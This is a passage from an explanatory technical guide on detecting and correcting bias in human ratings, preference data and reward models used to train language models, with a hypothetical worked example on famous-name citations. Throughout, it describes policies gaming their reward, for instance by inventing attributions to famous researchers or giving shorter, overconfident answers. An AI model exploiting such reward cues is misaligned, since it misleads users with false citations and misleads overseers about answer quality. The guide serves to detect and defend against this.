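| Length and polish | Strong: useless padding raised ratings of reviews by 0.56 points out of 7 | Yes | Padding, lists, bold text, a confident tone | Observed for lists and bold text; plausible for the rest (inference) |

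AI judges respond to the names of authors and institutions, but the evidence doesn't show whether models trained with these judges learn to exploit this. The judge trained on citations counted Google's and OpenAI's reputations in a paper's favor. The experiments that used this judge to train a policy didn't measure how often the policy's ideas mentioned famous companies.

Flattery can work on a rater who compares two anonymous answers and expects no future favor, because it takes effect as soon as they read it. This differs from the favors that jurors exchanged, since a juror who returns a favor may expect another one later.

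## How to detect contamination

A team that trains a model on human judgments can look for contamination in the raters' verdicts, the preference data, the reward model and the policy. It makes sense to test them in that order, because a bias is easiest to fix before a model has learned it. But finding no bias at one stage doesn't rule it out at the next. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to mention "AI" in every answer, although the judge that ranked the training data didn't favor the word.

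### Name swaps and blind ratings

In a name-swap test, the team puts different names on copies of the same work and assigns raters to the copies at random. Each rater should see only one copy of a work, since someone who sees more than one will guess the purpose. Including copies with no name, as in the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, shows how much a famous name raises ratings and how much an unknown one lowers them.

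The team also has to decide how many ratings to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, it needs about this many ratings in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 250 ratings per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, these differences are 0.5 and 0.2 points. With only 250 ratings per group, the team would detect the smaller difference about 20% of the time, so a non-significant result would be only weak evidence that there is no difference. The formula assumes independent ratings, so the team should use many different raters and works.

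Raters may already know who wrote a real paper, which makes an invented name unconvincing. In that case, the team can show some raters the paper with its real names (an open rating) and others the paper with no names (a blind rating). Comparing two ratings of the same paper removes some of the noise. If the two ratings correlate at 0.38, as they did at WSDM, about 156 papers with one rating of each kind are enough to detect an average shift of 0.25 standard deviations.

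Status bias means that names help famous authors more than others. Testing for that difference takes roughly 620 papers, half of them by famous authors, about four times as many as testing whether names affect ratings at all. A team that can wait a few years can also check whether ratings made with or without names better predicted the papers' later success, as Uchida did.

Both methods test only the factors the team chose to vary, so they miss other biases, such as a preference for polished prose. Paired ratings also understate the effect of names when raters guess the hidden authors.

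### Whether raters agree with themselves

A rater's verdict may not reflect a stable opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose four checks:

| Check | What the team does | What inconsistent ratings suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the rater to judge the same answer again later | The rater has no real opinion about it |
| Wording | Asks about two texts with the same meaning | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from the wording |
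| Order | Changes the order of the answers | The rater isn't considering them all carefully |
| Related items | Compares ratings of different texts that raise the same issue | The rater has no stable position on the issue |

The first two checks have revealed inconsistent ratings in existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, about 17% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

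The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others did. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes verdicts toward leniency. The scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, though, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

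Consistency checks can't rule out contamination, because a rater who always adds half a point for a famous name is consistent and passes them all. The team can adapt the repetition check by showing raters the same essay again weeks later, under a different name for some raters and the same name for others. The second group shows how much ratings change without a new name. If ratings change more in the first group, or shift in the famous author's favor, the name is affecting them.

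### Searching the preference data

Name swaps and consistency checks require the team to know what to vary. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for finding features that nobody suspected. It has three steps:

1. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
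2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model tests the description on 300 other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. Many of the refusals were appropriate, and users had voted for an unsafe answer instead. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other questions didn't change significantly.

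The method can also reveal a preference that a reward model is likely to generalize wrongly. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions, which probably explains the penalty better than hostility to environmentalism does, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize an emphasis on sustainability in answers where it is relevant.

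The features are only correlated with people's choices. Movva and colleagues also point out that researchers can't use a dataset to measure a preference for something that never differs within a pair. If both answers always cite famous researchers, nobody can tell from the choices whether raters like such citations. The 32 features capture about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. A cue that appears in only a few answers may not get its own feature.

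Failing to find a bias is therefore weak evidence that the data has none. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes another discovery tool, reports that the tool found known biases toward length and refusals in a public set of preference data. In one part of the data, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The tool couldn't distinguish between data with no superficial cues and data with cues it couldn't describe.

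### What the reward model values

Once the team has a list of suspected features, it can estimate how many points the reward model gives for each. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 160,800 pairs of conversations that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each conversation contained. Two were target features that the developers wanted to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how the reward changed with each feature, holding the prompt and the other features constant.

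Revel and colleagues compared a reward model trained on these pairs with an earlier one not trained on them. Training changed the reward for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points, and the reward for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So the model learned from the data to reward harmlessness, but it still rewarded eloquence.

In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave a higher score to the conversation that people had rejected. Many of these disagreements may not be mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two conversations as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so people's choices may often have been close to arbitrary. In the pairs where the reward model's ranking differed from people's both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's ranking matched people's only 34% of the time.

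To test for unwanted sensitivity to style, Revel and colleagues had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people's choices fell from 74% to 71%. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that AI labelers disagree about some of the features and that their method doesn't find spoiler features systematically. A team worried about status bias would have to add features such as "names a famous researcher" or "names a leading university" to the list. The team should also include each answer's accuracy. Otherwise, if answers that contain such names tend to be more accurate, the regression may attribute the effect of accuracy to the names.

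Only an experiment can show that the reward model responds to the feature itself. The team takes an answer, changes only that feature, and compares the rewards for the two versions. Fein and colleagues tested length this way with school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer (about 171), and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 477). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was the original or the wordier version.

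Edited pairs take little effort to produce because no person has to rate them, but an edit can easily change more than one thing. Adding "as Einstein showed" to a sentence adds a name, a claim of support and three words. It is better to replace one researcher's name with another's, and to include a control edit that replaces one unknown name with another. The team should record both the size and the direction of the difference in reward.

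Such tests have found cues related to reputation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that used edits of equal length to test a leading reward model. The model favored 10 of 17 tested features that an AI judge disliked, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports that another reward model seemed to favor "polished or prestigious language", one of six suspected biases found in a sample of 50 pairs of answers. Both results concern reward models' preferences, so the team still has to check whether a policy learns to exploit them.

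### Reward and quality during training

To check the policy, the team saves copies of it at regular intervals and has each copy answer the same new questions. It then plots the reward next to at least one measure that the reward model doesn't influence, such as blind expert ratings or the share of answers that pass a factual check, and counts how often each suspected feature appears. If reward and the feature keep rising while quality levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the feature. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, training made people approve of more answers while the share of correct ones barely changed.

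Testing the reward model alone isn't enough. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of error in their labels and optimized policies against them. Accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. The experiment measured true quality with other reward models, so it may have missed biases that all the reward models shared.

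Plotting reward against quality has a similar weakness when humans judge the quality. If experts also prefer the prose of a famous laboratory, their blind scores will rise along with the reward. Factual checks avoid this, but they cover only part of what makes an answer good. If quality levels off while reward keeps rising, the cause could be the suspected bonus or the limit of the policy's ability. The team can tell which by removing the bonus from the reward and training again.

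### When fixing one bias strengthens another

Removing a bonus can create a new problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They ran the training four times at each penalty level.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
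|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly the same, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, because phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add length. Reward models already tend to prefer confident answers, so a policy could earn a higher reward by giving short, confident ones.

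The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy on open questions fell by 15, and the researchers didn't test whether the policy was earning extra reward for confidence. The penalty may have damaged its factual answers in some other way. Accuracy also varied a lot across the four runs at the highest penalty, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Whatever caused the drop, a team that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

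In the simple case where the features of the policy's answers are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, penalizing one feature also reduces the features that usually accompany it and increases those that usually appear in its absence. Before correcting a bias, the team can therefore check what tends to replace the feature in the policy's own answers. For example, an answer that doesn't name a famous researcher might name a prestigious journal instead.

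A correction can also look successful if the team measures the bias across prompts instead of within them. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts the part of each reward that an answer's length predicts. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But a policy can gain reward only by producing answers that score higher than other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correction also made one reward model worse at picking the best of 64 answers to each math problem, and the share of correct picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

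Fein and colleagues developed another method, which did better. It finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes the activations' component along that direction before the model calculates the reward. On general questions, four of the five corrected reward models picked better answers than before, but the fifth picked worse ones. Fein and colleagues found that the method also reduced biases about uncertainty and position, but was much less suited to sycophancy or to a preference for particular models' styles. A preference for prestigious style might be similarly hard to remove, though they didn't test it.

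Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction works. In their proof, the corrected reward model gets the same test results every time, but the policies start with different habits. Depending on those habits, the correction can improve the policy, strengthen or weaken another irrelevant feature, or make the answers worse. They surveyed 30 published papers on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

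One recommended test is to use the corrected reward to train, or select answers from, at least two different starting models, then measure quality with an independent judge. The team running the test should track length, confidence, sycophancy and other plausible features together, including the ones it didn't try to correct. If it tests one feature at a time, each correction can look successful even though the policy has started exploiting a different feature. Even a broad set of tests can't rule out that the policy is exploiting a feature outside the set.

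### Removing a cue that carries information

A correction can also make answers worse by removing a cue that helped. In the proof by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward is the sum of quality and two irrelevant features, and the correction removes one of those features. With a drift penalty of 1, the correction raises quality by 0.5 standard deviations if the removed feature has a correlation of −0.5 with quality in the starting model's answers, and lowers it by the same amount if the correlation is +0.5.

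The team can look for this problem by removing the bonus gradually. In the noisy best-of-16 example, s has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If the judge gives s far too much weight (β = 2), choosing with this judge raises quality by 1.25 units. Removing the whole bonus also gives 1.25, so a team that tried only a full correction would conclude that the bonus was harmless. Removing two thirds of it gives 1.33, because s deserves some weight, but less than the judge gave it.

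If a partial correction improves quality and a full one doesn't, the full correction is too large. If no correction helps, the cue probably carried useful information, or the team corrected the wrong thing. Because of Goodhart's law, the team should measure quality after new training runs.

### From suspicion to verdict

A company training a model to answer science questions might find that the share of answers naming a famous researcher rises from 15% to 48% during training. This could be harmless, since better answers may cite more research.

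The team starts with edited pairs because they cost almost nothing. It takes 400 answers that correctly credit a finding to a famous researcher and makes two copies of each, one crediting a little-known co-author of the same paper and one naming nobody. Compared with naming nobody, the famous name adds 0.7 points of reward and the co-author's name adds 0.1. Replacing one little-known name with another makes no difference on average. The reward model therefore adds about 0.6 points for fame. The bonus is almost as large when the team credits the finding to a famous researcher who had nothing to do with it, so the policy can earn it by inventing attributions.

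Next, the team tests whether raters share this preference. It has 1,100 people compare the answer with the famous name to a rival answer, and another 1,100 compare the co-author version to the same rival. People choose the famous-name version 56% of the time and the co-author version 50% of the time, a difference of 6 points (95% interval about 2 to 10). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference equals about 0.24 points of reward, so the raters' bias explains less than half of the bonus.

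Much of the rest seems to come from a correlation in the preference data. Of the answers that raters compared, 74% of those that named a famous researcher were accurate, compared with 68% of the others. The reward model seems to have learned to treat a famous name as a sign of accuracy.

That sign stopped working during training. Over the second half, the average reward rose by 1.1 points while accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. The share of famous names attached to the wrong finding rose from 4% to 21%. The team concludes that the bonus contaminates the reward and that the policy is exploiting it.

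It then tries removing half or all of the 0.6-point bonus in new training runs.

| Bonus removed | Accurate answers | Answers that name a famous researcher | Answers that name a prestigious journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 48% | 12% |
| Half | 73% | 27% | 15% |
| All | 70% | 10% | 34% |

Removing the whole bonus for naming researchers makes the policy name journals instead, and a new set of edited pairs confirms that the reward model favors journal names too. A team that had counted only researchers' names would have chosen to remove the whole bonus, even though removing half of it gives more accurate answers.

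The team corrects both bonuses together and gives credit for a citation only when a program can confirm that the source exists and supports the claim. This keeps the useful part of the cue. In runs from two starting models, accuracy rises to 75%, invented attributions become rare, and answer length and stated confidence stay about the same. In blind comparisons, experts also prefer the new answers. The team adopts the correction and keeps the edited pairs to rerun on the next reward model.
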